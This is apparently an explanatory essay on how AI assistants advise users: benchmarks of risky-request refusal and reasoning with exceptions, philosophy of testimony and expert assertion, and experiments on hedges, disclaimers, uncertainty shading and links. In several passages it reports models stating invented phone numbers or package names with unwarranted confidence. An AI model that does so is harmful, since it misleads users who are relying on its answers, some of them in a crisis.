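Victims of abuse may know exactly what is relevant but be unable to say it safely. NYU's researchers would want to know who controls the device, account or network, whether that person's access is consensual, and whether a change could reveal the user's intentions. If an abuser reads the user's phone, it is a bad place to discuss any of this, and even a question the user doesn't answer may remain in the chat history.

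Questions also take time, and a person who has to answer ten of them before getting any advice may give up, so it makes sense to ask only when a plausible answer would change the advice. By that standard, the kidney question is worth asking before recommending a salt substitute but not before suggesting more herbs and pepper.

### Do good puzzle solvers give safer advice?

Six of the models that did well on Kirkpatrick and Sterken's puzzles were also tested by In and colleagues. The table compares their results and shows how step-by-step reasoning affected those on the puzzles and how the two-step prompt affected those on U-SafeBench. The puzzle results for GPT-4o are from its August 2024 version.

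| Model | Puzzles solved | Change with step-by-step reasoning | Risky requests refused | Change with two-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.0% | −0.3 | 63.8% | +19.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92.7% | −11.8 | 18.2% | −1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 89.0% | +5.0 | 31.9% | +16.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.9% | −15.6 | 22.8% | +4.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 86.4% | −18.4 | 17.2% | +2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.1% | +3.5 | 18.4% | +21.6 |

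Gemma 2 9B solved 93% of the puzzles but refused only 18% of the risky requests in U-SafeBench, so skill at the puzzles wasn't enough. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because only the puzzles provide the rule that makes the exception matter.

The effects of reasoning are more consistent across the two tests. The three models whose puzzle scores held steady or rose with step-by-step reasoning gained 16 to 22 points from the two-step prompt on U-SafeBench. The other three gained less than 5 points or got slightly worse. Reasoning may help with exceptions only once a model is fairly good at reasoning, but six models are too few to rule out coincidence.

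If so, newer models should benefit, since many reason before they answer. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested nine models, most of them recent, on conversations about invented objects and categories. New facts arrived one at a time, and after each the model had to say whether a conclusion still held. Reasoning helped. Qwen3-32B averaged 70.8% without it and was among the top three models with it. GPT-5.1, which ran without reasoning, correctly judged whether the conclusion still held 64% of the time in the easier default-reasoning puzzles and 55% in the harder ones.

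Nearly all the models were better at accepting a fact that supported their current conclusion than one that defeated it. Several correctly identified that a new fact weakened the conclusion but kept the conclusion. An assistant with that fault could acknowledge a user's ulcer and still recommend ibuprofen.

Developers may be able to train this fault out. Models have improved quickly at mathematics and programming partly because software can check their answers and reward the correct ones. According to *ArgGYM* (2026), tests and training of this kind are much less developed for reasoning with exceptions. *Enhancing the Medical Context-Awareness Ability of LLMs via Multifaceted Self-Refinement Learning* (2025) describes a more specialised approach, in which a model in training reviews medical answers for missing information and for groups at higher risk, such as children, pregnant women and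 people with several illnesses.

So far, newer models haven't consistently given safer advice. In the conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected, the high-risk share rose steadily from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. People may have asked the newer models harder questions, which would make those models look worse. HelpBench avoids that problem by giving every model the same questions. Its scores changed by a few points between versions of the same model, except for a 16-point improvement for Qwen. Neither study includes a model from the second half of 2026.

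## What does an adviser vouch for by naming an example?

Someone told to "use a password manager such as X" will usually infer that the adviser has some reason to think X is good. Is the listener justified in believing this, and what does the adviser have to know before naming X? These are questions about testimony, the philosophers' term for coming to believe something because someone said it.

### Why take anyone's word?

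David Hume thought that people believe witnesses because experience has taught them that reports usually match the facts. On this view, a listener needs evidence that the speaker is reliable. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, thought that people are naturally inclined to believe what they hear unless something counts against it. He pointed out that most people could not find independent reasons for believing a thousandth of what they hear.

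Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, objects to both views. If you already have good evidence that a speaker is reliable, you don't need to trust her, because you can rely on her as you would on a gauge. But if you need no such evidence, you have some right to believe even a hopelessly unreliable speaker.

Hinchman argues instead that telling someone something invites them to trust you. If a woman tells you it's noon and you don't believe her, she may fairly feel slighted, unless you have some special reason to doubt her. She has no such complaint if you only overhear her telling someone else and don't believe it. The person she addressed gets a reason to believe her just by understanding and accepting the invitation, whereas an eavesdropper has only evidence of what she thinks.

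Trust gives you a good reason only if the speaker is trustworthy on the subject and there is no good evidence against her that you ought to have. Hinchman compares this to memory. You can be justified in believing that you had cereal this morning without having checked how well you remember breakfasts, as long as your memory is reliable about such things.

You can also decline an invitation without insulting anyone. You may trust the woman but doubt her watch, because you saw her bang it on a lamp-post, or doubt the person who told her the time. People are often in this position when an adviser names an item. If a friend who knows a lot about fire safety recommends a smoke alarm she read about online, you can accept her general advice about alarms and still doubt the website.

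A speaker can also withdraw the invitation to trust. In one of Hinchman's examples, someone corrects a listener about the history of a paradox, adds "don't take my word for it" and names the ancient book to look in. The speaker still stands by the claim but no longer asks the listener to take it on trust. An adviser could do this for just one part of the advice, by urging a caller to ring a crisis line but sending them to the service's own website for the number.

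### What kind of act is advising?

Many philosophers treat advice as a kind of assertion, such as "you ought to water your seedlings". Others treat it as a directive, such as "water your seedlings!" Habgood-Coote (2024), in *Thinking Together*, explains how advice, understood as a directive, differs from an order. If a parent orders a teenager to be home by 10.30, the teenager can only ask the parent to relent. If the parent advises against drinking more than two beers, the teenager can ask what would be so bad about a third, and the parent ought to have an answer.

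Habgood-Coote thinks neither account covers everything people call advising. A friend can help you decide whether to leave your home town just by asking about your relationship, without stating a fact or recommending anything. On this third account, advising is a way of thinking together. The adviser treats your problem as if the two of you shared it, reasons from your goals and circumstances, and leaves the decision to you.

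The three accounts differ on what an adviser needs in order to go from recommending a kind of thing to naming an example. If advice is assertion, naming an example adds a claim. Suppose you ask where to get a sourdough pizza, and the adviser says to try an Italian place and then names one. Italian places may be the most likely to sell it even if this one doesn't, so the adviser needs separate grounds for each claim.

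If advice is a directive, the name isn't true or false, but the adviser still needs a reason to give it. Habgood-Coote notes that it would be strange to recommend a restaurant, Dotori, to someone while denying that they should eat there. Someone who knows only that restaurants of a certain kind tend to be good has a reason to recommend that kind, but little reason to recommend Dotori in particular.

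Thinking together seems to require less deference, because you can weigh a suggestion and reject it. That works well for general advice, such as whether to call a crisis line or ring a friend, but a phone number gives you nothing to weigh. Habgood-Coote accepts that some people are out of their depth and need a bare recommendation from someone trustworthy who has their interests at heart. Most of us are in that position with a phone number, however well we can think about the rest of the problem. So even an account of advice meant to avoid deference still needs it for names.

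The same account works better for the exceptional user. If advising means reasoning from the other person's circumstances, an adviser who tells someone to delete a tracking app without considering who controls the phone has advised badly, even if everything they said was true. On this account, asking who controls the phone is part of advising.

### Saying only what one knows

According to the knowledge norm of assertion, whose best-known defender is Timothy Williamson, an adviser, like anyone else, may assert something only if they know it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* sets out the evidence for this rule. "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd, although it could be true. People challenge assertions by asking "How do you know?", and it's no defence to reply that you never claimed to know. It also seems wrong to tell someone flatly, before a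 lottery draw, that their ticket will lose, even when the odds against it are enormous.

The lottery example raises a problem for advisers who name specific items. Suppose an adviser picks a phone number at random from a list on which 95% of the numbers reach a crisis line. The evidence that this number works is far weaker than the evidence that a given lottery ticket will lose. So if it's wrong to say "your ticket will lose", it's also wrong to say "this number reaches a crisis line", though "this number probably works" would be fine.

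Some philosophers think the rule is too strict. One rival requires only that the assertion be true, and another only that it be reasonable to believe. Two cases separate them:

- An adviser makes up a phone number and happens to get it right. This satisfies the truth rule but neither of the others.
- An adviser copies a number from a helpline's own website an hour after the line closed without notice. This was reasonable to believe, but it was false, so the adviser didn't know it.

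Defenders of the knowledge norm would say the second adviser broke the rule but has a good excuse. Sanford Goldberg makes the standard depend on the conversation, including what the listener needs and how easy good information is to get, which fits advice well. A crisis number matters a great deal and is easy to look up, so the standard for giving one should be high, and higher than for suggesting a soundbar.

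Ishani Maitra and Brian Weatherson argue that claims about what to do are an exception to the knowledge norm. If they are right, an adviser might properly say "you should call a crisis line" without quite knowing it. But "this number reaches a crisis line" is a claim about a telephone line, so their exception doesn't cover it.

### The doctor who has only a colleague's word

A stronger version of the knowledge norm adds that knowing something always entitles you to assert it. Jennifer Lackey offered a counterexample in 2011. Matilda is an experienced oncologist whose patient, Derek, has severe abdominal pain. His scans arrive on her day off, and Nancy, a competent medical student training in oncology, reviews them. Just before the appointment, Nancy has time to tell Matilda only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Matilda then tells Derek that he has pancreatic cancer, and the diagnosis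 is correct.

Lackey grants that Matilda knows the diagnosis, but her knowledge is second-hand and isolated, meaning she knows nothing else that bears on it. Lackey thinks Matilda still shouldn't state the diagnosis flatly, because an expert such as an oncologist ought to be able to explain or justify it, at least in part.

Bird and Hills (2024), in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, don't share her reaction. They describe Sarah, a haematologist. When a blood test result is straightforward, her laboratory sends her the result alone, because she would reach the same conclusion from the data every time. Otherwise, the lab sends her the data to interpret. Sarah tells a patient, Jonathan, that he is anaemic, and she has only the lab's word for it. This looks like good practice, and it's also how science works more widely. In televised briefings during the Covid-19 pandemic, England's chief medical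 officer, Chris Whitty, gave many figures that other people had worked out.

They also think that Lackey's view leads to an absurd conversation. On that view, Matilda may tell Derek that Nancy is reliable and that Nancy knows he has cancer, since neither claim draws on Matilda's expertise in oncology. Derek can then infer that he has cancer, but Matilda is not allowed to say "you have cancer".

In another of their cases, Jada Jones, an expert on sealing hot gases, advises a committee of Congress against using O-ring seals in a new nuclear reactor. When a member asks for an example of a failure, she cites the space shuttle Challenger, which she knows about only from colleagues who studied the accident. Nobody would object to this. In a similar case of Lackey's, the committee summons a NASA manager, Smith, to explain the Challenger disaster itself. He too relies on a co-worker's word, but here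 the committee would feel cheated. Bird and Hills attribute the difference to what the committee could reasonably expect when it invited Smith to answer that question, rather than to a duty that all experts have.

In *Expert Opinion and Second-Hand Knowledge* (2016), Benton changes the case so that Nancy is a fellow oncologist who sits in on the appointment. Matilda knows only what she knew before, but it no longer seems wrong for her to give the diagnosis, because Nancy can answer Derek's questions. So the fault in the original case can't lie in Matilda's grounds for the diagnosis. Benton adds that Nancy's opinion would do if Derek wanted that of any qualified oncologist, but if he wanted Matilda's own, she misleads him by seeming to give it.

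Lackey's supporters could defend a weaker rule instead, that an expert may state a conclusion only if someone present can explain it. Benton thinks even this rule is too strict. Matilda could say that the diagnosis isn't in doubt, admit that she hasn't yet studied the results, and book another appointment to go through them. Derek would then seem to have no complaint, except perhaps about her timing.

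### An assistant that has only a web page

Suppose an assistant accurately explains how smoke alarms detect different kinds of fire, then names an alarm model it found on a single web page. Assume for now that an assistant can know things and that the page is correct.

By Lackey's standard, the assistant shouldn't simply recommend the alarm. Its explanation of smoke detection makes it look like an expert, but it can only justify this choice by repeating the page. If Derek pressed Matilda, she would at least have to admit that she had no further justification. But a language model asked "why this one?" may write a fluent paragraph about sensors that has nothing to do with why it named that alarm.

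Bird and Hills would allow the recommendation if the page resembles Sarah's laboratory. That is a demanding standard, because the lab is highly reliable on easy cases and passes the hard ones to a specialist. A consumer organisation's table of test results has something like the lab's reliability on easy cases, but a shop's list of "best smoke alarms" is neither reliable in that way nor passes hard cases on. The assistant's position also depends on what the user asked. An assistant that mentions a model in passing while explaining how alarms work is in Jones's position, but one that was asked which alarm to buy is in Smith's, because the name is the answer.

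Benton's version suggests having Nancy present as a remedy. An adviser can do the equivalent by linking to the laboratory results, which let the user see why the alarm did well, rather than to a page that merely lists the alarm.

All three positions assume that the colleague knows. If the web page is out of date, or a fraudster wrote it, the assistant has no knowledge to pass on, and even the most permissive of these philosophers would not defend the recommendation. Bird and Hills add that Smith's credentials show he is reliable when he uses his own expertise, but that he could still be a poor judge of whom to believe. Similarly, an assistant's good explanation of smoke detection is weak evidence that it picks good web pages.

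### Reliable at what?

Many philosophers hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that mostly produces true beliefs. This view is called reliabilism, and its best-known difficulty is the generality problem, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed in 1998. Any belief comes from a process that fits many descriptions. If someone looks out of the window and concludes that there is a maple outside, the process could be described as eyesight, eyesight in good light, or identifying trees by their leaves. Each may have a different success rate, and Conee and Feldman argued that reliabilists had no principled way to choose among them.

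Users of an assistant face the same choice. Here is an invented record of 1,000 answers:

| How one describes the answers | Number | Correct | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health advice of every sort | 1,000 | 942 | 94.2% |
| General health advice, without phone numbers | 900 | 882 | 98% |
| Phone numbers for health services | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Phone numbers for services in small towns | 20 | 6 | 30% |

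When a person in a small town asks for a clinic's number, the answer belongs to three of these groups, so its reliability is 94.2%, 60% or 30%, depending on which group is used. Choosing the narrowest group doesn't solve the problem, because the narrowest is "this number, given to this person today", which is either 100% or 0% reliable, and nobody knows which until they call.

Hinchman faces the same difficulty, because trust is reasonable only if the speaker is reliable on the subject, and it isn't clear how broad a subject is. Hinchman doubts that anyone could settle this without context, and points out that being bad at remembering names doesn't make it unreasonable to trust your memory of breakfast. Remembering breakfast perfectly also doesn't show that you are good with names.

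The philosophical problem may have no general solution, but a user doesn't need one to see that "health advice" is too broad a group here. A useful group contains answers that tend to go wrong for the same reason. A model can put general advice together from thousands of related texts, but it can't work out a phone number that way, so a good record on health advice is no reason to trust the number. "Phone numbers for small towns" is a better group than "phone numbers" because models see small-town numbers less often, though 20 answers are too few to measure the error rate well.

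*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026), which proposes standards for professionals who rely on these systems, notes that a source can be reliable on average and still fail to recognise its limits in a specific case. An assistant with a 94.2% record that states everything with equal confidence has this fault. It would do less harm if it warned users that its phone numbers are less reliable than the rest of its advice.

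### Checks that work on people

People rarely have a table of success rates. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) goes through five ways people decide whether to believe what they read online, and argues that these methods work poorly with chatbots.

One way to decide whether to trust a claim is to ask whether its source is an authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot can't be one, because it models how people talk rather than the things they talk about. This objection applies more strongly to the 2023 version of ChatGPT, which Magnus tried, than to assistants that can look things up. If an assistant links to a helpline's own website, the user can rely on the website's authority instead, but has to open the page to do so.

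People also judge a source by its style, because someone who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics. That doesn't hold for chatbots, since training teaches them to write like experts whether or not the content is right. A phone number has no style, so a reader can only judge it by the sentences around it, which may be excellent even if the number is wrong.

Checking whether an answer is plausible can expose a ridiculous one, but Magnus argues that it can't confirm a sensible-looking one, because a chatbot gives no sign of when it is guessing. The check often fails to expose false names, because they can look plausible, like a made-up phone number with the right area code.

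A fourth method is to test a source on what you already know, and trust it on the rest if it passes. Magnus calls this calibration, but in research on language models the word means how well confidence matches accuracy.

When a person is right about the things you can check, you can reasonably trust them on the rest, because their knowledge is unlikely to run out exactly where yours does. But an assistant's knowledge may run out there. An ordinary user knows only what everyone knows about crisis lines, and models are most reliable on facts that thousands of pages repeat, so neither can be relied on for the local phone number.

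Magnus found a similar problem with ChatGPT. It could describe a much-discussed argument in the philosophy of science fairly well, but it often gave terrible answers about the related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label that only a handful of papers use. It once named Karl Popper as one of the three people behind the thesis. A user who had tested ChatGPT on the much-discussed argument would have trusted its answers about the thesis too.

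The last method is to consult several sources. Asking several chatbots is a poor way to do this because they can make the same mistake, as when five different models all invented the same package names. Magnus asks why anyone who is going to check traditional sources as well would use the chatbot at all. A fair answer for named items is that checking a name is often easier than finding one. Someone who has never heard of a helpline can't look it up, but once an assistant has named it, they can search for its official site. Magnus accepts that the five methods can work in combination and that the survey doesn't prove chatbots untrustworthy.

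### Do assistants assert anything?

The discussion so far has assumed that an assistant tells people things, which many philosophers deny. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for an asserter. Its outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it when it gets things wrong. They think that some models trained for accuracy may meet the first requirement, but that none of these models meets the second.

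On this view, as Williams and Bayne (2024) explain in *Chatting with Bots*, a sanction requires that people keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker be sensitive to this, and that losing credibility be bad for the speaker. Users can keep track of a chatbot's record, and developers use human ratings to train it. But nothing is bad for a chatbot if it has no interests. Butlin and Viebahn compare the chatbot to a thermometer with a button for reporting bad readings. The thermometer recalibrates itself after enough complaints, but no one would say that it had been making assertions or that the complaints had punished it.

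Williams and Bayne also see a case for treating chatbots as asserters. Companies build chatbots to inform people, and chatbots can often defend a claim, give reasons for it and withdraw it when someone shows that it's wrong, which is much of what people expect from an asserter. They settle on a middle category, "proto-assertion", suggested by the way children come to assert things. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, suggest making theories of assertion less human-centred so that they fit machines. By contrast, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions.

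If the assistant isn't the one making the assertion, perhaps someone else is. Philip Nickel compares artificial speech to a child asking for flour because her father sent her to buy it. The request is her father's, even though she says the words. On this model, OpenAI recommended the weak car seat through ChatGPT.

Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, thinks this works for simple orders placed through a voice assistant but not for open-ended conversation. Löhr imagines a future version of Amazon's Alexa that learns from its owner. The owner asks it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon can reply that the device works as advertised and is still learning, and its engineers could neither predict nor control what it did. When such a system tells you something false, you expect someone to answer to you for it, but no one can. Löhr calls this a speech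 act responsibility gap, and would rather widen the idea of responsibility to include chatbots than conclude that their output isn't speech.

The gap looks narrower for the named items that matter most. A company can foresee that people will ask for crisis lines and can maintain a list of them, even if it can't foresee every sentence. When Hart reported bad answers about crisis lines, Meta said it had fixed a fault, which suggests it had some control. Löhr also accepts that a company is liable if its product keeps going wrong. The argument is more convincing for a one-off mistake about an obscure shop. Löhr's remark that the wrongs chatbots can do are "relatively harmless" doesn't fit a false crisis number or a dangerous dose.

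### What remains if they don't

If the sceptics are right that assistants assert nothing, then nobody has invited the user's trust, and the user's belief can't be justified in the way Hinchman describes. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) uses a distinction between informants, whom we believe as speakers, and mere sources of information, such as thermometers. If an assistant is a mere source, the user needs the kind of evidence Hume asked for, that the assistant is reliable about this sort of thing.

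The knowledge norm and Lackey's duty to explain would no longer apply to the assistant itself, though a developer could still adopt either as a design rule. Bird and Hills's explanation of the Smith case is easier to apply to an assistant, because it depends on what people can reasonably expect from an arrangement. A company that offers an assistant for health questions creates expectations about the phone numbers in its answers, whoever or whatever is speaking.

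The generality problem still applies because it concerns processes, not speakers. For example, a thermometer that is accurate in a living room may be useless in an oven. Magnus's doubts mostly still apply too, because Magnus already assumes that chatbots have no beliefs in the usual sense.

The inference from "it named X" to "it has some reason to think X is good" changes most. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that language models aren't cooperative partners in conversation, which would remove the assumption behind that inference. A user can still draw conclusions from how X got into the answer. Perhaps many people have recommended it, a search returned a test report, or a fraudster's page ranked well. The first two are reasons to think better of X, but the user usually can't tell from the name alone which applies.

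## Do warnings and expressions of doubt change what people do?

A signal of doubt might help users who can't tell where a name came from. A company can put a disclaimer on its whole service, and an assistant can hedge a whole answer or flag only the item it may have wrong.

### One answer written three ways

Suppose a thief takes someone's bank card, and the victim asks an assistant what to do. The general advice, to tell the bank at once, is sound, but the phone number is a guess. With an invented bank and number, the answer could read:

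- With a standing disclaimer: "Call Northfield Bank now on 555-0142 and ask it to block the card." Small grey type under the chat box reads "AI can make mistakes", as it does under every recipe and poem.
- With a hedge on the whole answer: "I'm not sure, but I think you should call Northfield Bank on 555-0142 and ask it to block the card."
- With a mark on the doubtful item: "Call Northfield Bank now and ask it to block the card. The number may be 555-0142, but I haven't checked it, so use the one in your banking app."

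The hedge casts doubt on calling the bank, which is the one thing the victim shouldn't put off. If the phone number belongs to a fraudster, neither the hedge nor the disclaimer draws attention to the number.

A warning helps a reader locate an error only if it appears more often with errors than without them. In symbols,

odds of error after a warning = odds of error before × *P*(warning | error) / *P*(warning | no error)

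A warning that appears on everything is certain to appear whether a statement is right or wrong, so it doesn't change the odds that the statement is wrong. Suppose an answer contains four pieces of general advice, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and a phone number with a 20% chance. A reader who checks one of the five at random will find an error 4.8% of the time. If only the phone number carries a warning, a reader who checks it will find an error 20% of the time. A blanket warning may persuade people to check something, but it doesn't help them choose what. Readers who already know that models are worse at phone numbers than at general advice don't need the warning to make that choice.

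### A hedge on the whole answer

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the early experiments on hedging. In September 2023, 404 people answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four of the eight right. In one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones.

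First-person hedges still helped. People who saw them agreed with the AI 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% for people who saw no hedges. Their answers were also more accurate, at 72.8% compared with 63.9%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. People who worked without the AI were the most accurate, at 74.2%, but the AI in the study was wrong half the time, and few real assistants are wrong that often.

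That error rate probably explains why random hedges could help. People were agreeing too readily with an unreliable system, so any reason for caution was useful. Within the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. Hedging every answer would therefore improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 26% of the time, because the 8.4 points gained on wrong answers must outweigh the 3 points lost on right ones. For impersonal hedges, the break-even point is about 43%. These estimates are rough, come from an exploratory analysis, and treat every mistake as equally bad. Still, they suggest that hedging advice as reliable as "call your bank" does more harm than good, while hedging a phone number may well help.

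The strength of the wording matters too. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer when its opening phrase varied. They relied on it 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

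By contrast, people in the medical experiment still agreed with 73% of the answers that had a first-person hedge. Those answers came with supporting text and links, which may have outweighed the hedge. The general advice in a two-part answer might likewise outweigh a hedge about a phone number.

### A disclaimer on everything

By the formula above, a fixed disclaimer carries no information about which answers are wrong, but it could still make people think harder. Bo, Wan and Anderson tested this with 400 people in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024). Each person answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. The researchers then showed them advice from GPT-4o, selected to be good or bad, and had them answer again. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a request to verify it and adapt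 it to their problem, since the model "may not have complete information about your context".

On the logic questions, the disclaimer helped. Among people whose first answer differed from the advice, the share who rejected bad advice rose from 44% to 56%, and the share who accepted good advice rose from 66% to 71%. Neither change was clearly significant alone, but the ratio of the rate of following good advice to the rate of following bad advice rose significantly, from 1.17 to 1.62. On the jars, the disclaimer did not significantly improve that ratio.

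Each participant saw the disclaimer only four times, while someone who uses a chatbot every day will have seen one hundreds of times. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a notice that never changes, as hospital staff learn to ignore frequent false alarms.

In medicine, models have largely stopped giving such warnings. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), the share of answers to medical questions that contained a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. For interpretations of medical images, such as X-rays and photographs of skin, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The paper recommends requiring a disclaimer on every medical output, adapted to the type of question and the severity of the case. Adapting the disclaimer may matter more than requiring it, since a notice that changes with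 the risk gives readers some information about that risk.

A company can also place a disclaimer where few people will see it. *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory's 2026 investigation for the Guardian, found this problem in the summaries above Google's search results. Google has said the summaries tell people when it's important to seek expert advice or verify the information. According to the Irish Examiner's version, Google did not deny that its disclaimers are missing when users first see medical advice, or that they appear below the summary in smaller, lighter type.

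Google's statement and the Guardian's finding could both be true, because a summary can include general advice such as "see a doctor" without warning that the summary itself may be wrong. In the Guardian's story, as quoted by MIT News, Pat Pataranutaporn of MIT says that disclaimers "disrupt this automatic trust" and prompt people to think more critically. Bo and colleagues' results support that view for the logic questions but not for the jars.

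### A mark on the doubtful part

The most encouraging result for marks comes from a shopping task. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked people to choose from pairs of large cars by comparing their ratios of cargo space to length. In the first experiment, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or an AI search tool. The AI users took about half as long and did equally well on four easy comparisons. On a fifth, the AI tended to give the wrong cargo space for a Toyota 4Runner, and 47% of its users chose correctly, compared with 93% of search engine users. Nobody who got a wrong answer from the AI asked it again.

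In the second experiment, all 120 participants used an AI tool. One group saw plain text, another saw red shading on any measurement the model had given a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw green shading on the other measurements. On the hard comparison, 26% of the plain-text group chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red shading and 58% of those who saw both colours. Most people who saw shading asked more than one question, while most who saw plain text decided after one.

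The researchers designed the study so that the red shading would be useful. They gave the model the true measurements for everything except the first question of the hard comparison, so its errors were mostly in red and asking again usually produced the right figure. A real assistant may repeat its mistake when asked again, as models often do with invented package names. Marking such a name helps only if the reader checks it elsewhere, which is why the answer about the stolen card mentions the banking app.

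Results are worse when the marks are less helpful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. A quarter saw no sign of doubt. The others saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words.

None of the displays improved accuracy, which was 65.7% without them and between 61.7% and 64.8% with them. Shading words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, and the increase was no smaller when the AI was wrong. The diagram made people less likely to check other sources. They opened links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% among people who saw no scores, and searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram instead of checking elsewhere.

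The shading was a poor guide to truth because it showed how likely the model was to write each word, and a word can be unlikely just because a synonym would have done as well. Spatharioti and colleagues used the same kind of probability but shaded only the measurements, which have no synonyms and which the choice depended on. Some people in the medical study called the shaded words "visual noise". That study's three displays also differed in how they looked and how they calculated scores, so it can't show that marking smaller parts is worse in itself.

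Bo and colleagues also tested shaded words. On the logic questions, shading raised the share of people who rejected bad advice from 44% to 62%, but the share who accepted good advice fell from 66% to 52%. That drop could have been due to chance, but people seem to have become warier of all the advice. A phone number is easier to mark well than a logical argument, because the doubt is about one short item that the reader can look up.

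### Links and explanations

A link lets readers check an item themselves. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how links and explanations affect people's trust in an answer. They gave 308 people eight factual questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a right or wrong AI answer, and some answers included an explanation, three links or both.

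| What came with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Links made people more likely to agree with the AI when it was right and less likely to agree when it was wrong. Explanations made them more likely to agree in both cases. The last row is the most realistic because assistants nearly always explain their answers, and people in that condition still accepted about three-quarters of the wrong answers.

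When an answer had links, people opened at least one only 22% to 28% of the time. Some may have thought the list of links was evidence enough. In the 2024 medical experiment, one participant assumed an answer was right if the title of a linked page agreed with it.

The links in the 2025 experiment led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. But an assistant that has picked up a scam number may link to the page where the fraudster planted it, and a user who opens that page will find the same number. So a link protects people only if they can also judge whether the page is trustworthy.

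Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people relied less on those answers than on the other wrong ones. One explanation included the claim that Brazil has more than two-thirds of the continent's people, followed by population figures that come to about half. People can rarely spot a wrong phone number this way, because the advice "call your bank to block the card" is consistent with any number.

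A model's explanation can also be less helpful for checking a claim than the source. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), people checked facts that an AI had extracted from documents. Some could see the full document, some saw relevant passages, and others saw an explanation written by a language model. The explanations made checking quick, but they led people to trust the AI too much and miss errors. For a bank's phone number, the relevant passage would be the line on the bank's website where the number appears.

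People also judge answers by how useful they look. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of answers and asked which was more trustworthy. Information about sources helped them pick the better one, but their choices also depended on how clear the answers were, how easy they were to act on and what people already knew. "Call your bank on this number" is easier to act on than "call your bank", so adding a doubtful number could make the whole answer seem more trustworthy.

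The people who most need to check an AI's advice may be the least likely to do so. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who trusted the AI more tended to follow its advice more (a correlation of 0.43) and to use the underlying evidence less (−0.29). The link with evidence use is weak, since trust accounted for only about 8% of the variation in it.

### Does the doubt appear in the right place?

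Marking a phone number as uncertain is useful only if the model's confidence is lower for wrong numbers than for right ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared models' confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read the models' explanations. It used expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If people are 90% sure of a group of answers and 70% of those answers are right, the gap is 20 points.

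The models' own confidence had a much lower error than the readers' confidence. On multiple-choice questions, readers mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. A model therefore has some information about its own reliability that readers can't get from its usual explanations, and a mark could give them that information.

A model's expressed confidence is far from a perfect guide, though. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models are overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. If advice follows the same pattern, a model will express too much doubt about whether to call the bank and too little about the phone number it gives. This is only a guess, because Moore did not test phone numbers or product names.

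One way to detect doubt is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether its answers agree. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating uncertainty about separate parts of an answer, warns that this fails when a model repeats the same false claim every time, because the agreement makes the claim look especially certain. Invented package names that keep recurring cause this problem, and a closed helpline's old number could too.

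In the test of Gemini 3 Pro described earlier, declining to answer whenever two answers disagreed cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9% and right answers from 71% to 61%. If the model had instead marked the disputed answers as doubtful, it would have marked about two-thirds of the wrong answers and one-seventh of the right ones. About 13% of the unmarked answers (9 in 70) would still have been wrong.

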